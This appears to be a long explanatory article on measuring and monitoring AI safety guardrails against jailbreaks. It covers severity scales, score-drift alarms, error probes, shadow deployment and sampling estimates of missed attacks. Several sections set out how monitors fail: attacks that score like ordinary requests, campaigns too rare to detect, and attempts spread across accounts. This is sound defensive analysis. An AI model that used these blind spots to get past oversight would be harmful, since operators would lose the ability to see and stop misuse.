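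A company can get such a reduction by raising the threshold or by training a better classifier. Anthropic's description suggests that it mainly trained a better classifier, and the detailed rewriting makes that plausible. To show this, Anthropic would have to run both classifiers on the same private set of attacks and publish both catch rates alongside the 85% figure.

Refusals can also fall because a company decides to allow more requests. Claude Opus 5 has the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic allows all Opus 5 users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Some refusals that counted as catches under the old rules would therefore count as false refusals under the new ones. This can change both the catch rate and the false refusal rate even if the classifier has become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

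Fable 5.1, released in September, is better at hacking, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin. The company still reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. That comparison excludes the extra refusals the July classifier added to Fable 5.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

A catch rate counts every miss equally, whether the attacker gets a list of well-known software flaws or a working weapon against a power grid. The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about this difference, and the two sides had no common measure for it. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

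- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find out about it.

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it.

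If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe as competing models and tools improve, even if no one fixes it.

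A company needs to know both a guardrail's catch rate and the severity of the attacks it misses. Suppose two guardrails each face 1,000 attacks, and each level of severity is five times as serious as the one below. Guardrail A misses ten CJS-1 jailbreaks, while guardrail B misses one at CJS-1 and one at CJS-4. B has the better catch rate, 99.8% against 99.0%. But if a CJS-1 miss counts as 1, a CJS-4 miss counts as 5³, or 125, so B's misses total 126 and A's total 10.

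The scale would not have settled the argument over Amazon's report, but it does make clear that the disagreement is about capability gain. If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the level is CJS-0, however easy or broad the technique was. Someone who thinks the technique might have worked on harder targets would score the capability gain higher and could arrive at a much higher level. Scoring also depends on people's judgement, and a developer assessing its own model has an interest in low scores. The rule against lowering the total does not correct for any of the four scores being too low.

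No one can score a jailbreak that hasn't been reported. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but there could still be known jailbreaks of lower severity and unknown ones of any severity.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has released a similar scheme, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four axes, each scored from 0 to 3, that are nearly identical to the earlier scheme's. Two measure how serious a jailbreak is, and two measure how likely attackers are to find and use it. Capability gain again limits the final rating. A capability gain of 3 means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as one with no safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings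 before then.

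## An alarm that watches live traffic for change

Anthropic learned of the Fable 5 bypass because researchers reported it. An operator can also look for warning signs in its own traffic. It can't calculate a catch rate there because live requests aren't labeled. But the guardrail scores every request, and a sudden change in the scores may mean that users have started sending something new. Leong (2026) tested an alarm based on this idea in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*.

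### Comparing two sets of scores

The alarm uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A cumulative distribution gives, for each score x, the share of requests that scored x or lower. In this invented example, recent requests score higher than earlier ones:

| Score x | Reference, share at or below x | Last 100 requests, share at or below x | Gap |
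|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 66% | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 92% | 74% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 88% | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

If no score in between has a larger gap, the KS statistic is 0.18. As a formula, it is

D = maximum over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|

The operator collects reference scores from ordinary traffic and leaves them unchanged. If the operator kept updating them, a slow change in traffic might never produce a large gap. After each request, the monitor adds the request's score to the window, drops the oldest score and recalculates D. It raises an alarm when D exceeds an alarm level, which is separate from the threshold at which the guardrail blocks. To set this level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest D in each and used the 97th percentile of those values.

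### The 800 test runs

Leong tested four classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two much smaller ones built on a language model called DeBERTa. Each simulated stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five collections:

- paraphrased harmful prompts
- prompts in Singlish, a colloquial English of Singapore that mixes in other languages
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
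- real jailbreaks from public collections
- prompts with computer-generated endings meant to fool a classifier

With 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 scores, this made 800 runs. Leong paired each run with a stream that had no shift, and counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and the paired stream stayed quiet. The alarm succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. The other 106 failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on the paired stream, and none failed because the alarm missed the change.

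With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 requests after the change. The delay varied a lot between classifiers. It was about 24 requests for real jailbreaks sent to one of the DeBERTa classifiers and about 94 for Singlish prompts sent to Llama Guard.

The paired streams set off false alarms in 45 of the 800 runs, or 5.6%. Each stream was only 500 requests long. A chatbot with 10 million requests a day receives 20,000 stretches of that length, so the same settings would produce roughly 1,100 false alarms a day. An operator of that size would need a higher alarm level or a much larger window. The true rate may be higher than 5.6%, because Leong used some of the same prompts to set the alarm level and to count false alarms.

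### A change in scores or a fall in the catch rate

Leong stresses that the study measures how well the alarm detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a guardrail that caught every harmful prompt would have set off the alarm.

For example, the study's test software accidentally cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples with hidden harmful passages. The alarm still succeeded in 143 of the 160 runs with this collection, slightly more often than average.

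Changes in harmless traffic can also trigger the alarm. When Leong added code, creative writing and longer conversations to the harmless prompts for one classifier, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Using the mixed traffic to reset the alarm level brought the rate down to 2.6%.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If a guardrail gives a new kind of attack the same low scores as ordinary requests, it misses all of these attacks and the distribution of scores stays the same. When Leong used attacks designed to get past one classifier, that classifier's monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs, though a second classifier often scored such attacks very differently.

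| Change in traffic | Effect on the live catch rate | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A wave of known attacks that the guardrail catches | None, or a rise | Large |
| A wave of new attacks that score like ordinary requests | A fall | Almost none |
| More harmless requests for fiction | None | Can be large |

So an alarm is a reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the guardrail still works.

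### How common an attack must be

The alarm also misses attacks that are too rare. Suppose a new attack family makes up a share e of traffic and everything else stays the same. Let F be the cumulative distribution of the old scores and G that of the new family's scores. The distribution of all scores is then (1 − e)·F(x) + e·G(x), which differs from the old one by

e · [G(x) − F(x)]

F and G both lie between 0 and 1, so the new family can shift the distribution by at most e. The shift reaches e only if the family's scores don't overlap with those of other requests.

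The alarm has to distinguish this movement from chance. If a window contains n independent scores and the operator knows the reference distribution exactly, the probability that D exceeds d by chance is at most 2·exp(−2nd²). Setting this to 5% gives

d = √(ln 40 / 2n) ≈ 1.36/√n

For a window of 100, d is 0.136, so a new family has to make up about 14% of traffic before we can expect it to produce a gap that large.

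If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the distribution moves by at most 0.0001, which is more than a thousand times too little. About 99% of windows contain no attack at all. A larger window helps, but its size has to grow with the square of the attack's rarity:

| Attacks as a share of traffic | Smallest window | Time at 10 million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 184 | 2 seconds |
| 1% | about 18,400 | 3 minutes |
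| 0.1% | about 1.8 million | 4 hours |
| 0.01% | about 184 million | 18 days |

The last row can't be achieved in practice, because harmless traffic would have to stay the same to within one request in 10,000 for 18 days. The difference between weekdays and weekends alone is probably larger than that.

The alarm also needs a larger share of attacks than the formula gives. The alarm level has to be higher because the reference is only a sample and because any of the hundreds of overlapping windows the monitor checks could trigger a false alarm. In one of Leong's comparisons, the alarm level for a window of 100 was 0.187 with a reference of 500 scores and 0.292 with a reference of 100. In a simulation where the share of attacks stayed constant, a window of 100 detected them at least 80% of the time only when the share was about 20% or more. The average delay of 40 requests comes from streams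 in which every request after the change was from the new collection, so about 40% of the window was new when the alarm went off.

A mass campaign could make up 20% of traffic, but on a service with 10 million other requests a day, attackers would have to send about 2.5 million. An operator could look for smaller campaigns by monitoring each account separately, since a few hundred attacks may be a large share of one account's requests. But monitoring more accounts would produce more false alarms.

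Piet and colleagues measured a slow rise in misses over nine months. That rise would probably not have triggered the alarm, because the additional misses made up less than 1% of the prompts in their dataset.

Other methods add up small deviations over a long period. In Leong's simulation, two of them took about 930 requests to detect attacks that made up only 4% of traffic. Their performance on real traffic is uncertain. When Leong tested one of them on mixed harmless prompts, its false-alarm rate was about 7% in one run and 100% in another, and Leong could not explain the difference.

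### Counting probable errors

An alarm would be more useful if it responded to the guardrail's errors instead of any change in scores. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes one that estimates how often the guardrail is wrong.

The method uses two small probes that read the guardrail's internal numbers to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. One checks "safe" verdicts for missed attacks, and the other checks "unsafe" verdicts for harmless content that the guardrail refused. The probes learn from labelled examples but need no labels on live traffic. The system raises an alarm when the number of probable errors stays above its normal level.

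Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama Guard 3 with ten simulated campaigns, each from a category of harm that was missing from the probes' training data. Each campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 requests. The alarm detected all ten campaigns in every run, at a median of 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 420 of the campaign's prompts had arrived.

This alarm responds to something closer to the catch rate, but it still needs a large attack campaign to trigger it. It also depends on the probes detecting the guardrail's errors. An attack that gets past both the guardrail and the probes would go unnoticed, and the test did not include attackers who try to do this. The operator needs access to the guardrail's internal numbers, so the alarm cannot be used with guardrails that another company runs as a service.

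### Resetting the threshold after an alarm

Once an alarm has gone off, an operator might want to adjust the guardrail immediately, before anyone has labelled the new traffic. Conformal adaptation tries to do this by resetting a cut-off so that the error rate returns to a target, such as 10%. It builds on a method called conformal prediction:

1. Take a set of labelled examples. For each one, subtract the probability that the guardrail gave to the correct label from 1. The result is high when the guardrail was badly wrong.
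2. Choose a cut-off that about 90% of these results do not exceed.
3. For a new request, calculate the same number for both possible labels, "harmful" and "harmless", and keep every label that does not exceed the cut-off.
4. If exactly one label remains, use it. Otherwise, the guardrail abstains, and the operator might have a person decide.

The remaining labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time (a rate called coverage), as long as new requests come from the same population as the labelled examples. When traffic shifts, that assumption fails, so conformal adaptation gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic and recalculates the cut-off. This works only if some old examples resemble the new traffic, the weights are accurate, and the correct label for a given text hasn't changed.

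To calculate the weights, Leong trained a simple model to distinguish old requests from new ones by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a classifier uses to represent text. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the two groups perfectly, so every old example was treated as unlike the new traffic and got the minimum weight. Because the weights were all equal, applying them hardly changed the cut-off.

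The software gave no error message. A common check on such weights, the effective sample size, was at its maximum of 300, which would normally look healthy. The table shows coverage on the paraphrased prompts:

| Classifier | Before the shift | After it, without adaptation | After it, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
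| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers made it harder to separate old from new requests perfectly, which raised coverage on real jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure the effect on the other collections. In all the results, every labelled example was harmless and every request after the shift counted as harmful, an extreme change that would be rare in real traffic.

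Even when conformal adaptation works, coverage is an average over all requests. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a guardrail that labels everything harmless is right 99.99% of the time and meets a 90% target. An operator who wants a minimum catch rate would have to choose the cut-off using only labelled attacks, and those attacks would have to resemble the new ones.

### When the underlying model changes

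A guardrail can also get worse when the company updates the model it depends on. Some guardrails, such as the probes that Fomin and Anthropic tested, read another model's internal numbers. An update changes those numbers, so the weights a probe learned on the old version may no longer fit.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, using 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's embeddings, then disturbed the embeddings to imitate an update to the model. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. But its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 80%. An operator who monitored only confidence might not have noticed the failure.

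The experiment doesn't show that ordinary updates are this harmful. Sahoo and colleagues never updated a model, and they list the size of real changes as unknown. They describe their disturbance as 2% of an embedding's length, or a turn of about one degree, but it seems to be much larger. By their formula for random noise, an error of 0.02 in each of 896 numbers adds up to 0.02 × √896, or about 60% of the length, and turns the embedding by roughly 31 degrees.

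A complete collapse would also be easy to notice on live traffic, since a guardrail that guessed would refuse about half of all harmless requests. A partial failure would be harder to notice. If an update lowered the scores of only one attack family, refusals would not rise, and the KS alarm would not detect the change unless that family was common.

The company does at least know when it will update a model, so it can rerun its test attacks on the new version before release. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier with every update and testing it on fresh labelled examples.

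### Shadow deployment

A company can also test a new guardrail on real users' requests before relying on it. In a shadow deployment, the new guardrail scores live traffic, but only the existing safeguards block anything. Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate of its 2026 classifiers this way, during the month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A shadow deployment measures the refusal rate very precisely. With 10 million requests a day, a rate of 0.05% is 5,000 refusals, and random variation would change a day's count by only about 140 either way. No user is wrongly refused while the company collects the data. The company can also use the scores as a reference for a KS alarm. This avoids the false alarms Leong got by setting the alarm level on too narrow a range of prompts. However, any attacks already in the traffic become part of the reference, and the alarm will treat them as normal.

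The company learns more by comparing the new guardrail's verdicts with those of the old one. Here are invented results for one day:

| Verdicts | Requests | Attacks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Both block | 3,000 | not checked |
| Only the old guardrail blocks | 2,000 | 5 |
| Only the new guardrail blocks | 1,000 | 30 |
| Neither blocks | 9,994,000 | unknown |

If people label the 3,000 requests on which the guardrails disagree, the company learns that the new guardrail catches 25 more attacks a day and refuses 1,025 fewer harmless requests. It can therefore tell which guardrail is better on this traffic without knowing the total number of attacks.

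This comparison doesn't cover attackers who respond to the new guardrail. Attackers have nothing to adapt to when a guardrail never blocks anything, so the attacks in the traffic are at most adapted to the old one. Anthropic therefore had to test its system's resistance separately, with red teaming.

The company still doesn't know either guardrail's catch rate, because nobody has checked the 9,994,000 requests that both let through.

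## Estimating how many attacks got through

In a guardrail's logs, a missed attack looks like a harmless request, because the guardrail let both through. To count misses, people have to read requests that raised no suspicion. Nobody can read ten million of them a day, but people can estimate the total number of misses from a random sample. YouTube has the same problem with videos that break its rules, and in 2021 it began publishing an estimate based on random sampling.

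### YouTube's violative view rate

The violative view rate is the share of YouTube views that go to videos that break its rules, not counting spam. Google's *Transparency Report* gives the rate as 0.63% to 0.72% for the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08% to 0.09% for the last quarter of 2024. YouTube counts views because a video does more harm if more people watch it. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* compares a video that gets 100 views in more than a day with one that gets thousands in the few hours before it is removed.

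Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, describes the calculation. (Google commissioned this review from Barnett, a statistician at MIT.)

1. A classifier gives each video a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for videos more likely to break the rules.
2. YouTube sorts views into four groups by score and puts videos without a score, such as very recent uploads, in a fifth.
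3. Every day, it draws a random sample of views from each group, taking a larger fraction from the riskier groups.
4. Trained reviewers decide whether each sampled video breaks the rules.
5. YouTube multiplies each group's violation rate by the group's share of all views and adds up the results.

Barnett works through a hypothetical day with a true rate of 0.20% and a sample of 4,000 views. The last column here follows from his figures:

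| Group | Share of views | Violation rate | Views sampled | Violations found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |

Reviewers would find about 24 violations, compared with 8 if YouTube drew all 4,000 views at random. Dividing 24 by 4,000 gives 0.6%, which is three times too high because the sample overrepresents risky videos. The weighting in step 5 corrects the estimate to 0.20%.

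Under a standard rule, each group's share of the sample is proportional to W·√(p(1 − p)), where W is the group's share of all views and p is its violation rate. This reduces the estimate's standard deviation to 0.054 percentage points, from 0.071 with simple random sampling. Averaging over the 91 days of a quarter gives a margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points.

YouTube recalculates the sample sizes every day from the violation rates of the previous 90 days, so more of the sample goes to any group where violations are rising. Barnett suggests that 30 days might be better when rates change quickly. He endorses the method but did not assess the classifier, the quality of the reviewers' work or the underlying data. His conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, apparently by mistake, since his table has 0.17% to 0.20%.

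YouTube's removal counts don't show how many bad videos got through. YouTube removed 11.15 million videos from April to June 2026, according to Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US*. Google reports more than 20.7 million removals in the second half of 2025, or about 10.4 million a quarter. The increase could mean that YouTube caught a larger share of bad videos or that people uploaded more of them.

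Automated systems were the first to detect 11 million of the 11.15 million videos YouTube removed, or about 99%. Users and organisations first reported the other roughly 154,000, which the automated systems had missed. The 99% isn't a catch rate, because it leaves out every violating video that YouTube never removed.

### Random sampling behind a guardrail

In the constructed example of a chatbot with 10 million requests a day, the guardrail blocks 960 of 1,000 attacks and lets 40 through, along with about 9,994,000 harmless requests. The company can count the 960 by having people label the 5,960 blocked requests. To estimate the other 40, it has to sample the requests that passed:

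| Unblocked requests labelled | Misses found, on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 2.5 million | 10 | below 0.01% |

A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain no misses. The earlier calculation for a test with no misses then gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of unblocked requests are attacks. But 0.03% of ten million is about 3,000 missed attacks, so the guardrail could have caught as few as 960 of 3,960 attacks, or 24%.

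Even ten misses give only a rough estimate. If the company spreads 2.5 million labels over a month and finds ten misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 to 74 misses a day, or a catch rate between 93% and 98%. At a minute per label, the labeling would take more than 40,000 hours.

YouTube's task is much easier because violations are more common there. In late 2024, about one YouTube view in 1,200 was of violating content, while in the example one request in 250,000 is a missed attack. A simple random sample of 4,000 views or requests a day would find about 300 violating views in a quarter on YouTube, but only one or two missed attacks on the chatbot.

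### Sampling high-scoring requests more often

The company could copy YouTube and concentrate on requests that the guardrail nearly blocked. With a threshold of 0.5, suppose the unblocked requests divide as follows:

| Guardrail's score | Requests | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 100,000 | 30 |
| Below 0.3 | about 9,894,000 | 10 |

Finding ten misses in the upper band takes about 33,000 labels instead of 2.5 million. These misses are useful for training, but the company can't use them to estimate how many attacks with scores below 0.3 got through.

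To estimate the total, the company has to sample both bands and weight each labelled request by the number of requests it represents. Suppose it labels 20,000 requests from the upper band and 10,000 from the lower one. Each request from the upper band represents 5, so finding six misses there would give the correct estimate of 30 for that band. Each request from the lower band represents about 989. In about 99 samples out of 100, the company finds no misses in the lower band and estimates a total of about 30. In the other, it finds one and estimates about 1,020. Over many samples, the estimates average to the correct total of 40, but no single estimate is likely to be close to it.

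YouTube's rule would therefore put about 85% of the labels in the lower band. Even then, the company would need roughly 850,000 labels to match the accuracy of 2.5 million random ones. Weighted sampling reduces the labeling by about two thirds, far less than one might expect from the drop to 33,000.

The sampling estimate is least accurate for the attacks the company most needs to find. Suppose attackers start sending 100 requests a day from a new family, and the guardrail scores them all below 0.05. The guardrail now misses 140 of 1,100 attacks, so its catch rate has fallen to 87%. A sample of 10,000 requests from the lower band still contains none of the misses about nine times in ten. The estimate then stays at about 30 misses, which implies a catch rate of 97%.

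YouTube's daily adjustment of its sample sizes wouldn't correct this. It works on YouTube because reviewers find about one violation a day even in the lowest-risk group. The chatbot's reviewers would usually find nothing in the lower band, so the adjustment would have no rise to respond to. The company should at least publish the upper confidence bound with its estimate. If reviewers found no misses in 10,000 labels, that bound would still be about 3,000 misses a day in the lower band.

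### A second detector

A detector that works differently may give a high score to attacks the guardrail scores low. The company can run it on all traffic without blocking anything and have people label what it flags. The company can also use the results to estimate the total number of attacks with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals.

Suppose the second detector catches 60% of the attacks the guardrail blocks and 60% of those it misses. Of the 1,100 attacks, it flags 576 of the blocked ones and 84 of the missed ones. The guardrail therefore caught 576 of the 660 attacks that the second detector found, or 87.3%, which is its true catch rate. Dividing the 960 blocked attacks by this rate gives the correct total of 1,100. If the second detector wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, reviewers have to label about 10,000 unblocked requests a day.

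The calculation assumes that the two detectors' misses are independent. Detectors trained on the same public prompts will tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose the second detector still catches 60% of the attacks that the guardrail blocks but only 20% of those it misses. It then flags 576 of the blocked attacks and 28 of the missed ones, which gives an estimated catch rate of 95.4%. The company would believe it was missing 47 attacks a day when it was missing 140.

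Two detectors are more likely to be independent if they look for different things. Piet and colleagues' active monitoring, for example, tests whether a prompt also works on other harmful requests, and it caught many computer-generated attacks that their trained detector missed. A detector that reads only the answers may recognise harmful content however the request is disguised. Neither method is fully independent of a guardrail that also reads answers, and an attack that gets past both detectors never enters the calculation.

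### The Good-Turing estimate

The company may also want to know how many kinds of attack it has yet to see. Suppose its staff have confirmed 200 attacks and sorted them into families, and eight of the families appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next attack belongs to an unseen family is

(families seen exactly once) ÷ (attacks seen) = 8 ÷ 200 = 4%

This works because each of the 200 attacks can be treated as the next attack after the other 199. It would have been new to someone who had seen those 199 only if no other attack came from its family, which is true of 8 of the 200. So the next attack should come from a new family about 4% of the time. Alan Turing developed the idea while working on the Enigma codes during the Second World War.

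The figure is rough at this sample size. If five other families appeared exactly twice, the standard error would be about two percentage points, so the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to 8%.

*STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, in which testers run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. It treats kinds of program behaviour as species and inputs as specimens. If a million inputs have produced three kinds of behaviour exactly once each, the next input has about a three in a million chance of producing a new kind. A fault that no input has triggered counts as an undiscovered species, so this chance also estimates the remaining risk.

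Red teams could use the estimate to decide when to stop. If 30 of a team's 60 successful attacks were each the only one from their family, about half of its next successes would come from new families, so stopping would leave a lot undiscovered. But the estimate depends on how the team defines a family. If the team treats every reworded prompt as a separate family, the estimate is 100%, and if it puts everything under "role-play", the estimate is zero. A fuzzer can classify behaviour automatically, for example by which parts of a program an input runs, whereas people have to decide when two jailbreaks use the same idea.

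The estimate also assumes that the next attack comes from the same source as the first 200, with the same mix of families. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states this as an assumption that the attacker has similar or fewer resources than the tester and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. It calls for new methods where these assumptions fail.

These assumptions fail when attackers adapt. If the company trains its guardrail on the 200 confirmed attacks, people whose prompts stop working will look for others, so the update changes the mix of attacks. Next week, half of all attacks might come from a family nobody used before. The company can check past data for such changes by calculating the estimate from the first 100 attacks and comparing it with the next 100. If it estimated that 5% would come from new families but 20 of them did, the mix was not stable.

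Even with a stable source, the 4% may not hold for all live attacks, because the 200 are only the attacks that somebody noticed. If the guardrail and the reviewers miss every attack from one family, that family will also be absent from the next 200 confirmed attacks. The 4% therefore estimates the chance that the next confirmed attack comes from a new family. The share of all live attacks that come from new families, which is u in the weighted average for the live catch rate, may be much higher. Using 4% for u could therefore make the estimated catch rate far too high.

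### Reviewers' mistakes

All these methods depend on people labelling requests correctly, and when attacks are rare, even a tiny error rate can make the estimate far too high. Suppose reviewers wrongly label one harmless request in 1,000 as an attack. In a sample of 10,000, they will mistakenly report about ten missed attacks, while the sample contains only 0.04 real ones on average. Scaling up to the whole day then gives an estimate of about 10,000 missed attacks instead of 40.

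There is a standard correction. If q is the share of requests that reviewers label as attacks, t the share of real attacks they recognise and m the share of harmless requests they mistake for attacks, then

true share of attacks = (q − m) ÷ (t − m)

But the company would have to know m extremely precisely. Even if it knew m to within 0.01 percentage points, the estimate could be off by about 1,000 misses a day in either direction.

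A better remedy is to have a second person check every request that the first one labels as an attack. There are few such requests, so this adds little work. If both reviewers make mistakes independently at the same rate, false reports fall to one in a million, or about ten a day alongside the 40 real misses. Ambiguous requests will often mislead both reviewers, though, so the real improvement would be smaller.

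By the same reasoning, YouTube's reviewers must wrongly mark fewer than about one harmless view in 1,000 as a violation, since otherwise their mistakes alone would push the rate above the reported 0.08% to 0.09%. The rate doesn't limit how many violations they could fail to recognise. Barnett considers both kinds of error uncommon, because reviewers can consult colleagues and language experts, and YouTube allows 14 days after each quarter ends for correcting mistakes.

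The rate also changes when the rules change. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the rate in early 2025. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025) reports that YouTube encouraged moderators to leave up some videos that may break its rules if they are in the public interest. If the reviewers who label the sample apply this looser standard, the rate will fall even if people watch the same videos. An AI company that changes its definition of an attack should therefore relabel some old samples before comparing estimates.

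Companies can reduce the cost by having AI models label the sample, but the labelling model may miss the same disguised attacks as the guardrail and label them harmless. Human labels on part of the sample would reveal this only if that part were large enough to contain some of the missed attacks.

### Privacy

YouTube's reviewers mostly watch public videos, but a chatbot company's reviewers would read private conversations. Almost all of the 2.5 million requests in the random sample would come from people who had done nothing wrong, and some would include medical details or business secrets.

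Sampling high-scoring requests lets the company read fewer conversations, but the loss of privacy falls more heavily on people who write about sensitive subjects for good reasons, such as nurses, novelists and security engineers. Removing names and account details helps, although a long conversation may still identify its author. The company could also have a model read the conversations first and show reviewers only those it flags, but this again limits the estimate to attacks the model recognises.

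If the company promises some customers that nobody will review their requests, its sample doesn't cover them. The guardrail's catch rate could be lower for these customers than for everyone else, especially if attackers learn about the exemption and use those accounts.

### Reports, accounts and old logs

User reports can also help a company find attacks it missed. On YouTube, people who dislike a video can flag it, and users were the first to flag 123,855 of the videos that YouTube removed from April to June 2026. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has no such reason to report it. Victims of prompt injection do have a reason, and they may notice that an agent did something strange. A bug bounty also gives outsiders a reason to report jailbreaks.

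Companies can also search public sources for new attacks. YouTube's *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025) describes an Intelligence Desk that follows news, social media and user reports to detect new trends in harmful content. The same approach can find jailbreaks that people share online, but not those they keep to themselves.

A company can find missed attacks that no single request would reveal by reading the unblocked requests from accounts with several blocks. If the guardrail catches 96% of an attacker's tries and the tries are independent, someone who makes 20 will have about 19 blocked. Suppose 200,000 people each send 50 harmless requests a day, and the guardrail wrongly refuses 0.05% of them. If those refusals were random, only about one account every two days would get three or more in a single day. In practice, false refusals cluster, so a chemist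 might get three in a morning.

Reviewing accounts also helps when someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. It is much less useful against an attack that works the first time, because the account has no blocked requests to draw attention to it. Attackers can also spread their attempts across many accounts.

Anthropic looks for missed attacks in two of the ways described earlier, by having Claude assess conversations for misuse and by keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

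Stored logs let a company correct an old estimate. Suppose a new type of attack appears 100 times a day, and the guardrail catches 30 of those attacks each day. If the company discovers the new type after two weeks, 980 attacks have already got through. A retrained guardrail that recognises 98% of them would find about 960 in the logs, and the company would also learn which accounts sent them. Reviewers would still have to separate these attacks from the harmless requests that the new version flags.

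The search can't start until somebody recognises the new family. If that takes 50 days and the company deletes its logs after 30, the logs from the first 20 days of attacks are gone.
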